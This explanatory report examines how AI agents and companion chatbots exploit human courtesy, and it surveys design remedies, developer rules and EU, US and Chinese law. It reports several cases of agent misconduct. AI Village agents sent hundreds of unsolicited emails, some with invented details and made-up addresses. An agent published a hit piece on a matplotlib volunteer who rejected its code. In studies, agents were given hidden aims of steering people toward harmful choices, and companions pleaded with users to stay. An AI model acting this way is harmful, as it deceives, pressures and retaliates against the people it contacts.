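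The agents don't seem to have sold much. Yun reported no orders in 26 days, and another agent offered Koebler's publication a story about how almost nobody was buying. These are the agents' own accounts, and complaining about poor sales may be a sales tactic. If the accounts are accurate, the emails did little for their senders but still took up the recipients' time.

### Unwanted gratitude

Agents can impose on people without asking for anything. On Christmas Day 2025, the non-profit Sage told the agents in its AI Village experiment to do random acts of kindness. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed what happened next from the logs. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, and thanked him for his work, which made him furious. The agent had already thanked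 two other famous programmers in the previous half hour.

*Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, from It's FOSS, quotes AI Village as saying that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails and that other recipients also complained. Thanking someone is about as polite as a message can be, and at least one of the emails said no reply was needed. But people value thanks partly because someone took the trouble to write, and an agent can copy the polite wording without taking any trouble.

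The project's agents had also sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks that autumn. Most contained errors or invented details, and most never arrived because the agents had made up the addresses. Adam Binksmith, who helped create the project, thought the kindness emails had wasted little of anyone's time, but he still had the agents instructed to stop sending unsolicited email. Willison objects that the decision to take up a stranger's time should stay with humans.

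A few people do agree to agents' requests. In June 2025, Larissa Schiavo offered to help AI Village's agents with an event after reading that she was their "primary hope". She wrote to them three times in 24 hours, not realising they were offline. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo attributes her response to flattery, which she suspects was unintentional. She didn't think the agents would be disappointed if she refused, but she knew people were excited about the event. Her account fits the idea that people extend courtesy to the humans behind a machine.

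### When volunteers have to say no

Open-source projects are more exposed than most inboxes because their volunteers are expected to look at code from strangers. The maintainers of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, have faced a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. People pasted in some of it, and agents submitted some on their own.

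In February 2026, the matplotlib volunteer Scott Shambaugh turned down a submission from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human to be involved in new code and had reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to do it, as a favour to a newcomer who could learn from it. When an agent completes such a task, a newcomer loses that chance to learn.

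The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh. He reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Refusing a request normally threatens the asker's face, but here it also put his own reputation at risk. Shambaugh didn't give in, but another volunteer who has read about the case might, out of fear rather than politeness.

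Nobody could hold the agent's operator to account. In a later post, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, Shambaugh reports that the operator came forward anonymously and called the agent a social experiment. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and had left it running for six days after the attack without explaining why.

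A person who pesters volunteers under their own name soon gets a bad reputation, which is one reason most people don't do it. Someone who acts anonymously through an agent avoids this penalty, and as Shambaugh points out, one person could run a hundred agents. The case is better evidence that an operator can stay hidden than it is of what agents do unprompted, for which it is weak evidence because it is unclear how much the operator encouraged the blog post.

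### Testing what works

An operator with many agents can test different wordings and keep the best one. Someone who makes 100 requests can't learn much this way. If they try two wordings on 50 people each and the first gets 10% to agree, the second would need about 32% for them to reliably tell it was better. With 100,000 requests, an operator could try 40 wordings on 2,500 people each, enough to detect the difference between a 1% and a 2% agreement rate.

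An operator can find out which wording works best by testing, without knowing why it works. A company that tested Jessie's five manipulative goodbyes would soon settle on the hint that she had one more thing to say, because it kept people writing the longest. If a guilt trip worked best, the company would choose that instead, even if nobody had set out to make people feel guilty.

It is less certain that better wording would help much. When robots tried several ways of persuading people, often none was clearly best, and an experiment with language models had a similar result. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people invented dilemmas about money or emotions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent.

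One version of the agent tried to help. A second had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people changed their preferred option:

| Change after talking to the agent | Helpful agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
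| Money: switched to the best option | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| Emotions: switched to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Emotions: switched to the best option | 28% | 12% | 13% |

The paper's abstract gives 36% instead of 28% for the helpful agent in the money dilemmas, but the gap is large either way. Adding the tactics made almost no difference. Sabour and colleagues conclude that manipulation could spread widely because it takes no special expertise. An operator only has to supply the aim and can then copy the agent as often as they like.

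Courtesy probably explains little of this. When the third agent could choose its tactics, it tried to make people feel good in 46% of its replies about emotions and 30% of those about money. It used guilt trips in only 5% and 2%, respectively. Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful, which suggests they trusted the advice. They had also come to the agent for help with a choice that cost them nothing. Someone who gets an unexpected request from a stranger has less reason to trust it.

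### Five agents and one donor

Several agents can also try to persuade the same person. Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, put each participant in a group chat with five agents that discussed giving to Save the Children. Before and after the chat, participants said how much of their pay they would donate, up to $5. Some participants chatted with agents of a similar age, gender, ethnicity and job, and the rest with agents whose identities differed from their own.

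When the agents were similar to the participants, the average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04, compared with a rise from $0.16 to $0.38 when they were dissimilar. Eight of 13 people with similar agents gave more than they had first offered, compared with 4 of 16 with dissimilar agents. People also reported more peer pressure from similar agents. One participant said, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

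The study had only 29 participants, so a few generous people could account for much of the difference. It also had no group that heard the same arguments without the agents or from a single agent, so some people may have given more simply because they had learnt more about the charity.

If the effect is real, it comes mainly from conformity rather than reluctance to refuse a polite request. The two can still combine, since a request is harder to refuse when everyone else in the room has just accepted it. A human fundraiser would need five helpers for every donor to create that impression. Creating it with agents takes a few extra lines of text, and the agents that appear to donate have no money to lose.

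### Could people become less polite to each other?

If people start to assume that every polite request comes from a machine, they may become curter with human askers too. Suppose this halves the share of people who agree to a human's request, from 10% to 5%. Someone who needs ten helpers would then have to ask about 200 people instead of 100. The operators whose agents caused the change would do none of this extra asking.

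Some evidence suggests that habits people form with machines can carry over to how they treat each other, though it mostly concerns people who give AI instructions. Gu, Chen and colleagues call this "norm leakage" in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*. They argue that people learn to be blunt with chatbots, because chatbots are helpful however users speak to them, and may then be blunt with each other. Chatbots that flatter users could make this worse by rewarding bluntness.

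The clearest experiment they review, by Tey and colleagues, had 1,261 participants. Everyone worked with the same language model, but some believed it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI were more demanding towards it and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly. The difference in harshness was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who knew they had worked with an AI would be the harsher judge about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

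Other experiments suggest that bad experiences with machines can change how people treat each other. In an economic game with 4,171 people, those who had played with uncooperative bots later cooperated less with humans. In another study, people who had been treated unfairly by an AI became less willing to punish human wrongdoers. Both situations resemble dealing with a badly behaved agent more than using a chatbot, but neither study tested people who repeatedly have to refuse polite requests from machines.

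The findings also mostly cover short periods. Gu and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how long such effects last or how large they are outside experiments. They cite a four-week study in which people who used AI more also socialised less. But the study had no comparison group without AI, and lonely people may use chatbots more. Some users might even practise patience with a chatbot. Text messages had also made people brief with each other well before chatbots became common.

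Becoming less polite might not be all bad, since some people find it too hard to say no. But it would hurt those who depend on strangers' goodwill, such as a charity volunteer or someone who really does need a seat.

### Habit, filters and ordinary spam

People may get used to requests from machines and stop feeling anything about them. AI Village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, although the models had become much more capable. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, thinks this is partly because a fundraiser run by AI is no longer new. But the public could also no longer join the agents' chat, and the agents aimed most of their appeals at other AIs, which may explain much of the fall.

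People agree to these requests less often as they get used to them, but they may not receive fewer. If the share who agree falls from 1% to 0.1%, an operator needs a million requests instead of 100,000 to get 1,000 favours. At one cent each, the requests still cost less than the favours are worth. The number of refusals rises about tenfold, so each refusal must become about a tenth as unpleasant to keep the total unpleasantness the same.

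Filters could stop many requests before anyone sees them. Koebler points out that email providers largely solved an earlier spam crisis, and the messages to Tedium all came from the iLands domain, which is easy to block. Other agents are harder to filter. The one that wrote to Schneier said it had set up its own mail server, and AI Village's agents used ordinary Google accounts. A filter that looks for the same text in thousands of inboxes will also miss emails that each discuss the recipient's own work.

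Personal agents might eventually refuse requests on their users' behalf. In 2026 Google announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent that can connect to its user's Gmail, as Willison noted. If an agent like this turned down other agents, its user wouldn't have to feel rude. But it would also have to recognise the requests its user wants to see. A filter strict enough to stop all 40 emails to Sebo might also stop an email from a student with a serious question about Sebo's research.

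Sceptics can also point out that spam already has nearly all of these features. Spammers send messages for almost nothing, hide who they are and keep whatever wording works. Few people feel rude when they delete spam, so the sceptics are probably right that agents that send a single email may add little except volume.

The main difference between an agent and ordinary spam is that an agent can reply to an excuse, express disappointment or ask for something smaller, so the recipient may have to refuse several times. Phone agents can do this from the first sentence. The Chinese lender's AI already got promises from many borrowers this way. Those borrowers owed the money, so a stranger asking for a favour would succeed much less often, but even a 1% success rate would be enough to keep many campaigns going.

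## Which design choices make refusal easy?

Refusing is easiest when people can do it without answering the agent, giving a reason or facing a second request. Designers can allow this without making the agent curt, and most of the loss falls on whoever profits from the extra compliance. The evidence is uneven, however. Experiments with chatbots support replying neutrally when users say goodbye, but the evidence for letting people decide alone comes from experiments in which humans made the requests.

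### What people object to

Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2024), in *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, collected examples of machines speaking to people in ways they disliked. They surveyed 80 adult smartphone users in August 2022, just over half of them in Britain. Eleven of these people then spent up to a week keeping a diary of phone notifications that bothered them, gave an interview and joined one of three online workshops. The survey produced 84 examples of notifications and 62 from other machines, such as self-checkouts, and the diaries added 125 entries. The researchers sorted this material into themes, including four manipulative tactics:

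| Tactic | Example | Survey respondents | Diary entries | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being pushy | A language app asks, "Got 3 minutes now?" | 26% | 20% | 1 of 11 |
| Playing on emotions | An app says it will miss a user who is leaving | 21% | 10% | 5 of 11 |
| Mothering | A phone tells its owner to wind down for bed | 8% | 5% | 6 of 11 |
| Being passive-aggressive | An app's mascot complains that the user is ignoring him | 6% | 0% | 0 of 11 |

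The researchers asked only about bad experiences, so the percentages do not show how common these tactics are. They also did not measure whether anyone complied. But some comments describe something very like a courtesy obligation. One person said of the language app's reminder that "the sense of obligation that is created is unpleasant". Another felt sad about ignoring an app but wanted to be free to ignore it. All the participants knew that a person had scripted the messages, so knowing this does not always remove the feeling.

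Alberts and her co-authors make five recommendations. Machines should be open about what they can do and what the companies behind them want. They should let people negotiate how the machine treats them, and should not assume that people need help. They should not reduce people to predictable traits, and should respect personal boundaries even when they have enough data to get personal. The advice on negotiation is the most relevant to refusal. One participant complained of having no way to tell an app that one reminder was enough.

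Participants also wanted neutral language (61% of survey respondents) and machines that stay in their role as a tool or service (44%). These preferences come from English-speaking adults who were thinking mainly about notifications. People may welcome more warmth from a chatbot they chose to talk to, and one workshop group thought a human-like manner suited robot companions for the elderly.

### Letting people leave

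When a companion app replies neutrally to a goodbye, users have nothing to answer, so they don't have to find a polite way to say goodbye again. In De Freitas's experiment, people left soonest when the reply was neutral. The wellness app Flourish shows that a companion app can accept a user's goodbye.

The reply should also leave out questions and hints, since hinting at something left to say kept people longest. If something needs the user's attention, the app can tell them directly. "Your booking isn't saved yet" lets a user decide whether to stay, but "before you go..." makes them write back to find out what it's about. The company loses some engagement, and a few users may miss a chat they would have enjoyed. The app should make an exception for someone who seems about to harm themselves, because a plain goodbye could be dangerous.

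Banning agents from claiming to be hurt or in need would block appeals to guilt and pity. Experiments provide only modest evidence that such claims work on strangers. Jessie's plea kept people only a little longer than the neutral goodbye did, and most people who heard a robot beg to stay on switched it off anyway. Chen and Hiniker's interviews suggest that the claims may work better on people who have spent months with an AI companion.

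The ban should cover statements about feelings but allow practical facts. A delivery robot that can't press a lift button has to be able to say so. Most companies would lose little, because people said the plea would make them more likely to stop using the app. Role-play apps would lose more, since some users want a character who misses them. These apps could let users turn this behavior on and have the character stop it when the user says goodbye.

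### Making "no" as easy as "yes"

Refusing should take only one tap if agreeing does, so that people don't have to compose an excuse. A phone agent could offer one key for yes and another for no, and treat hanging up as a no. The best evidence comes from the experiment by DellaVigna and colleagues, in which giving fell once households could tick a box on a doorknob flyer to decline the charity's visit. But the charity lost those donations, some of which may have come from people who would have been happy to give after hearing the appeal.

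Limiting an agent to one request per person stops it from wearing down people who find it hard to refuse twice. The woman who moved for a cleaning robot in virtual reality did so because she expected it to keep bugging her. But a second request doesn't always work. Most people in Goslar who refused the robot's large request also refused the small one. A second request still takes up people's time, even when it fails. Pushiness was the most common of the four tactics in both the survey and the diaries that Alberts and colleagues collected.

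The limit would do harm if it also stopped useful reminders, such as those from an app that someone has asked to remind them about their medicine. So it should apply only after a refusal, such as declining a survey, and only the person who refused should be able to lift it. It should also cover the principal and not just the agent, because otherwise a company could have five agents ask once each.

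Giving people time to decide away from the agent reduces the pressure to please the asker. It also reduces insinuation anxiety, the fear that a refusal will look like an accusation. In the Pittsburgh lotteries, many people gave up the worse option once the adviser had left the room. That adviser was human, and a machine may create less pressure to begin with. A delay also means that some people who meant to agree will forget. It makes sense for a subscription, a large donation or a request for personal data, but not when a robot is waiting at a lift.

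A delay makes refusal easier only if doing nothing counts as a refusal. If the agent phones the next day for an answer, the person still has to refuse it directly.

### Saying who is asking

An agent that says whom it is acting for lets people judge whom a refusal would affect and who gains if they agree. Otherwise, they might do a favour for a market research company while thinking they are helping a lost tourist. In the survey and studies by Alberts and colleagues, participants often wanted machines to be open about their intentions and abilities, and one asked of a friendly machine, "Is it trying to help the company?"

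However, naming the principal can also make refusal harder. Turning down a fundraiser felt worse when the charity was local, and in Pittsburgh more people followed bad advice after the adviser announced what he stood to gain. The pressure there was much weaker when the experimenters disclosed the interest instead and choosers knew the adviser was unaware of the disclosure. An agent can't be unaware of its principal in quite the same way, but the app can show the principal's name and interest in a fixed label instead of having the agent mention them in its appeal.

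Some principals, such as someone asking about a medical condition, have a good reason to stay private. Their agent could say that it is acting for a private individual, and people could take that into account.

A less human voice or appearance weakens the social cues that make people respond to an agent as they would to a person, and makes the agent harder to mistake for one. One person surveyed by Alberts and colleagues said that the more human-like a system is, the more they feel "supposed to treat it like a human". The robot that asked for directions got help far less often without a human face on its screen.

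A harsh synthetic voice is probably the least selective of these design choices, because it lowers compliance with good requests as well as bad ones. The robot that asked for directions, for example, needed them. Such a voice would also be tiring for blind people and others who rely on speech. A clear, pleasant voice that people can recognise as artificial seems a better compromise. A label alone may not be enough, since a third of the people who chatted with "Jessie (bot)" still thought it was human.

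### Limiting contact with strangers

A limit on contacting strangers reduces how many requests people have to refuse, while the other choices make each refusal easier. A platform could require a person to approve each message, or cap how many messages its agents send to the same address. The cap would have to apply to all its agents combined, since each of the 40 emails Jeff Sebo received may have come from an agent with no record of the other emails.

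Another option is a fee. Suppose a favour is worth $20 to the operator and 1% of people agree. Each request is then worth 20 cents on average:

0.01 × $20 = $0.20

A fee of 25 cents per message would make this campaign lose money. Someone who chose recipients carefully and got 10% to agree would still expect $2 per request, well above the fee. So the fee mainly discourages requests that nearly everyone refuses. But it would not stop a fraudster who takes $500 from one person in a thousand, because each message would bring in an average of 50 cents.

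Any such limit will block some messages that people want, such as a warning from an agent that has found a security flaw. If platforms exempted messages that ask for nothing, they would also let through the thank-you email that infuriated Rob Pike. Human approval is slower but handles both cases better, as long as the approver reads what the agent wrote.

### What developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that would forbid most of the tactics described so far, at least towards users. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by psychological manipulation or concealing relevant facts. A model also must not start flirting or become unduly familiar. In one of the document's examples, a user feels lonely, and the model may offer to talk but may not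 say that the user is special to it or that talking to them makes it happy.

These rules on closeness are in a section that app developers cannot override, so a company that builds a companion on an OpenAI model shouldn't be able to instruct the model to plead with users. But the company can still write the goodbye message and have the app display it, and the model's training has no effect on that message.

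In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also commits to optimising for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its products that does users no good. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update that clarified how models should relate to teenagers.

OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these values, supporting human agency, means strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves. Another, care, includes attending to everyone affected and following social norms. A stranger who gets an agent's email is affected, so care gives the model a reason to consider the burden of refusing on that person.

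Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged, so the ban on using the models for large-scale manipulation remains. The new version also says that a model should not get around restrictions by delegating to others. An agent that has to stop after one refusal should therefore not send another agent to ask again. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples are easy cases, which don't teach a model what to do in hard ones. A hard case here might be an AI companion that says it looks forward to tomorrow's chat, which could be a pleasant farewell or mild pressure.

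Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement. Its guidance for the model, *Claude's constitution*, permits appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant, and tells Claude not to optimise for engagement or reliance. Businesses may not use Claude to manipulate their users through false urgency or emotional exploitation. The document also tells Claude to be honest and considerate towards people it deals with on someone else's behalf, although Claude does not represent their interests.

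Anthropic acknowledges that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. That is a drawback for something as simple as a goodbye, where a fixed rule would be easy to check and rarely do harm.

Google's most relevant commitment is in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, which added harmful manipulation in September 2025. The addition concerns models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm on a large scale. A chatbot that acts hurt when a user logs off would fall far below that threshold.

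### Do models keep to these rules?

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". So models need to be tested against their developers' rules, and the existing tests cover only part of the problem.

*DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 language models for six kinds of dark pattern. One kind, "user retention", is a chatbot's attempt to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. Across all six kinds, the models showed a dark pattern in about 48% of test conversations. The prompts were designed to provoke this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Other language models scored the conversations, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

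OpenAI reported in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that an October 2025 update to ChatGPT cut the share of responses that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the work, and the new tests include one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. But OpenAI set the standards itself, and a relative cut doesn't show how many bad responses remain. If 10% of responses fell short before, between 2% and 3.5% still would.

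Independent results from 2026 are less reassuring. In the CoMPASS tests by Singh and colleagues, most models encouraged a simulated user's growing attachment.

These tests measure how a model treats its user, but not how an agent treats a stranger who has turned it down. Testers could measure this quite cheaply by having an agent request favours from simulated people, half of whom refuse, and counting how often it asks again, asks for a reason or expresses disappointment. They could run De Freitas's farewell test on each new model in much the same way. Testing whether the agent's behaviour makes people give in would require real participants.

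### Courtesy shown and courtesy demanded

The main difficulty with restricting politeness is that people like polite machines, and with good reason. Nobody would benefit if agents stopped saying "please". In Babel's lift experiment, people trusted the robot less and felt more reactance when it gave an order than when it asked politely.

A workable rule is that an agent may show people as much courtesy as it likes but may not demand any in return. Courtesy shown is what the agent does for the person, such as greeting them, thanking them or apologising for an interruption. Courtesy demanded is anything that leaves the person owing a reply, an excuse or comfort. These invented messages show the difference:

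| Situation | Courtesy shown | Courtesy demanded |
|---|---|---|
| The user says goodbye | "Goodbye, sleep well." | "Leaving already?" |
| The agent asks a favour | "Could you answer two questions? You can ignore this if you'd rather not." | "Please don't let me down." |
| The person refuses | "No problem, thanks for your time." | "Oh. Can I ask why?" |
| The user hasn't opened the app | "Here's the reminder you asked for." | "Have you forgotten about me?" |

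Agents could follow the rule and keep most of what makes politeness useful. A participant in the study by Alberts and colleagues made a similar distinction, saying that pleasantries such as "please" were fine but that a machine trying to be a friend was "cringy". Businesses would lose the compliance that comes from discomfort, but the rule is meant to prevent that compliance.

An agent should be about as friendly when people refuse a request as when they agree. If it thanks them warmly for agreeing and turns cold when they refuse, they will learn that refusing gets them treated worse. Designers can check for this by comparing how the agent responds to "yes" and "no".

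The two kinds of courtesy are not always separate, because kindness can make people feel obliged to give something back. People did more for Fogg's computer after it had helped them, and sympathetic chatbots got people to reveal more about themselves. An agent could be charming for a week and then ask for a favour in neutral words. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping help and requests apart, so that a chatbot doesn't comfort someone and ask them for money or personal data in the same conversation.

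If a company is unsure whether warm wording is merely pleasant or puts pressure on people, it can test the wording. Suppose 45% of people agree to a warmly worded request when they have to answer the agent, and 35% agree when they can refuse unnoticed. With plain wording, the figures are 38% and 34%. The warm wording then adds 7 points when people have to answer, but only 1 point when they can refuse unnoticed. The other 6 points come from people who agree only because they can't refuse unnoticed, so the company should use the plain wording.

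## What does the law already forbid?

The law already forbids some pressure that relies on politeness, mainly when a company uses it to sell something or when it is likely to cause serious harm. It hardly covers an agent that writes to a stranger to ask for a favour. The most common rule requires a machine to disclose that it is one, but doesn't stop it from pleading. China goes furthest, because companion services there must stop when a user asks to leave.

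### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2, 2025. DLA Piper (2025) breaks the ban down into elements, and a regulator has to show all of them:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
- The techniques appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
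- The result is, or is reasonably likely to be, significant harm to that person or someone else.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a regulator does not have to prove that anyone meant to manipulate. A company therefore can't defend itself by saying that its chatbot learned to plead during training.

Significant harm is the hardest element to show. Jessie's plea kept people in the chat 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did, and few regulators would call that significant. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission's guidelines count dark patterns as manipulative techniques only when they are likely to cause significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the guidelines' examples of systems unlikely to cause such harm, which include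 companion systems, even those designed to be engaging, as long as they use no manipulative or deceptive practices. A companion that claims to be hurt does not clearly meet that condition.

The case is stronger for someone who has spent months with a companion, because the Act's introductory recitals recognise harm that builds up over time. A regulator could point to lost sleep, money or friendships, but would need evidence that the pleading caused the loss. So far, most evidence on long-term users comes from interviews.

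Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness alone is not on the list, and this ban also requires significant harm. The German regulator's page *Prohibited practices* notes that Article 5 needs a case-by-case assessment and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so courts may interpret the article differently.

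### The duty to say "I am an AI"

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, and the Commission said it would start enforcing a wider set of rules from the same date, including the ban on manipulation (Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)).

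The European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, in June 2026 (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). It gave companies some of the extra time they had hoped for on many parts of the Act, postponing the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The duty to tell people they are talking to a machine kept its original date.

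Article 50 doesn't require an agent to say whom it works for. An agent can open with "I'm an AI assistant", ask a café's neighbour to answer a question as a favour, and not mention that a market research company will use the answer.

### EU consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to businesses that deal with consumers, whether or not they use AI. It bans misleading claims and omissions, as well as aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to impair people's freedom of choice. The business's conduct must be likely to make the average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise take, but unlike Article 5, the directive does not require significant harm.

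The directive also lists practices that are always unfair. One is telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. The legislators had salespeople in mind. Still, some of the iLands agents came close to this when they offered their services and wrote that their budget was running out. A court would have to decide whether an agent's running costs count as a "livelihood", or whether only its operator has one. The list also includes persistent and unwanted solicitations by phone or email.

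It is less clear whether the directive covers a goodbye, because a user who stays in a chat buys nothing. On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would settle this. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, and describes this as a reading of the directive that has emerged over the years. A regulator could therefore already try applying that reading.

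The proposal would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) carries over the existing bans, including the list of practices that are always unfair, and adds rules on dark patterns and addictive design. Three of the additions matter for courtesy:

- Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that it would cover every trader with an online interface, while the similar ban in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms.
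- A blacklist would ban ten dark patterns outright. In the leaked draft, these included presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and constantly pressing people to change a decision, according to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*.
- Article 17 would cover features that encourage compulsive use, including certain AI interactions. Companies would mostly have to let users switch them off.

The blacklist's ban on constant pressure arguably covers a chatbot that tries to keep the user talking after every goodbye, but it does not cover one that asks "You're leaving already?" once. Regulators would also have to decide whether a chatbot's reply is part of the "interface", since the proposal may have been written with buttons and menus in mind more than conversation.

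The off switch seems poorly suited to preventing the exploitation of courtesy. Users who feel guilty about leaving a companion may also feel guilty about switching off its affection, so the switch could be hardest to use for those under the most pressure. The Commission considered switching off attention-maximising features by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares the resulting opt-out to cookie banners, which leave the work to users. She also warns that companies could use the switch to defend manipulation that other parts of the text forbid.

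None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after they enter into force. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements that the Commission pursues itself.

### Unfair and deceptive practices in the US

The US has no federal counterpart to Article 5. The nearest general rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

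Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial. Suppose an app responds to a million goodbyes by pleading with users to stay, and each goodbye takes 26 seconds longer as a result. The users lose about 7,200 hours in total, worth roughly $144,000 at $20 an hour. But users can close the app, so the company would argue that they could easily have avoided the loss. Under the same statement, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, which excludes much of what long-term users complain about.

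Deception may be easier to show. If a chatbot says "I need you" and the company knows it needs nobody, the company has made a false claim about its product. The company could reply that reasonable adults take the line as fiction, as they would a doll's "I love you". That defence would be weaker for an app that tells users its companion has real feelings, or for one used by children.

In September 2025 the Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they earn money from engagement with their companion chatbots, develop the chatbots' characters and measure harm to children and teenagers. The Commission was using its power to study an industry, so it did not accuse any company of breaking the law or set new rules. The companies' answers could show whether they measure what happens after a user says goodbye, which outside researchers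 can't see.

### AI voices on the phone

Phone calls face stricter rules than text. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. Callers generally need prior consent to phone a mobile with such a voice, and written consent if they are selling something. The message must begin by identifying who is responsible for the call. People can sue for $500 per illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law.

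At those rates, a campaign of 100,000 illegal calls could cost its operator $50 million, so it no longer pays to phone everyone to reach the 1% who agree. But the operator faces that risk only if someone can find them. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that courts need not follow the agency's reading of the Act, so a defendant can argue that a conversational AI voice isn't "artificial", though the word's ordinary meaning makes that difficult.

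Charities have more freedom. They may make up to three artificial-voice calls in 30 days to a home landline without consent, as long as people can opt out. The Federal Trade Commission Act generally doesn't cover non-profits, but the Commission's telemarketing rules do cover companies that charities hire to raise money by phone. Those companies must promptly name the charity and say that they are asking for a donation.

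US federal law restricts email much less than automated calls. The CAN-SPAM Act lets businesses send a first commercial email without permission if it includes a postal address and a way to opt out. A request for an unpaid favour usually isn't commercial, so most of these duties don't apply. EU law is stricter, and generally requires consent before anyone sends individuals marketing by automated call or email. EU data-protection authorities have said that marketing includes charity appeals.

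### State laws on bots and companions

California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying or selling something, or to influence their vote. It doesn't cover using a bot to get a free answer, a favour or company. Operators who disclose that they are using a bot are not liable under the law.

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, has applied since January 1, 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. Operators also need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the companion is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

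New York's law has applied since November 5, 2025. It requires a similar procedure for suicidal users. It also requires a notice that the companion is not human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours. The notice at the start need not appear more than once a day. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law bans an AI companion from asking an adult to stay. In New York, a companion could tell a user that it isn't human and, fifteen minutes later, say it will be heartbroken if they leave.

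### China's rule on leaving

China's interim measures on human-like interactive AI, in force since July 15, 2026, cover services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Providers must offer an easy way to leave and must stop promptly when a user asks to, whether by button or by typing. They must also remind users that they are talking to AI, and remind them of the time after two hours of continuous use. The measures forbid using emotional manipulation to lead people into unreasonable decisions.

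A regulator can check the rule on leaving without judging anyone's feelings, by sending a farewell and reading the reply, much as De Freitas's team did with six apps. It would not matter whether the reply used guilt, curiosity or a question, so the hint that kept people longest would be as suspect as the plea, provided the provider treats an ordinary "I'm heading off now" as a request to leave. But a provider might recognise only a set phrase or a button, and its app could then still answer an ordinary goodbye with "before you go".

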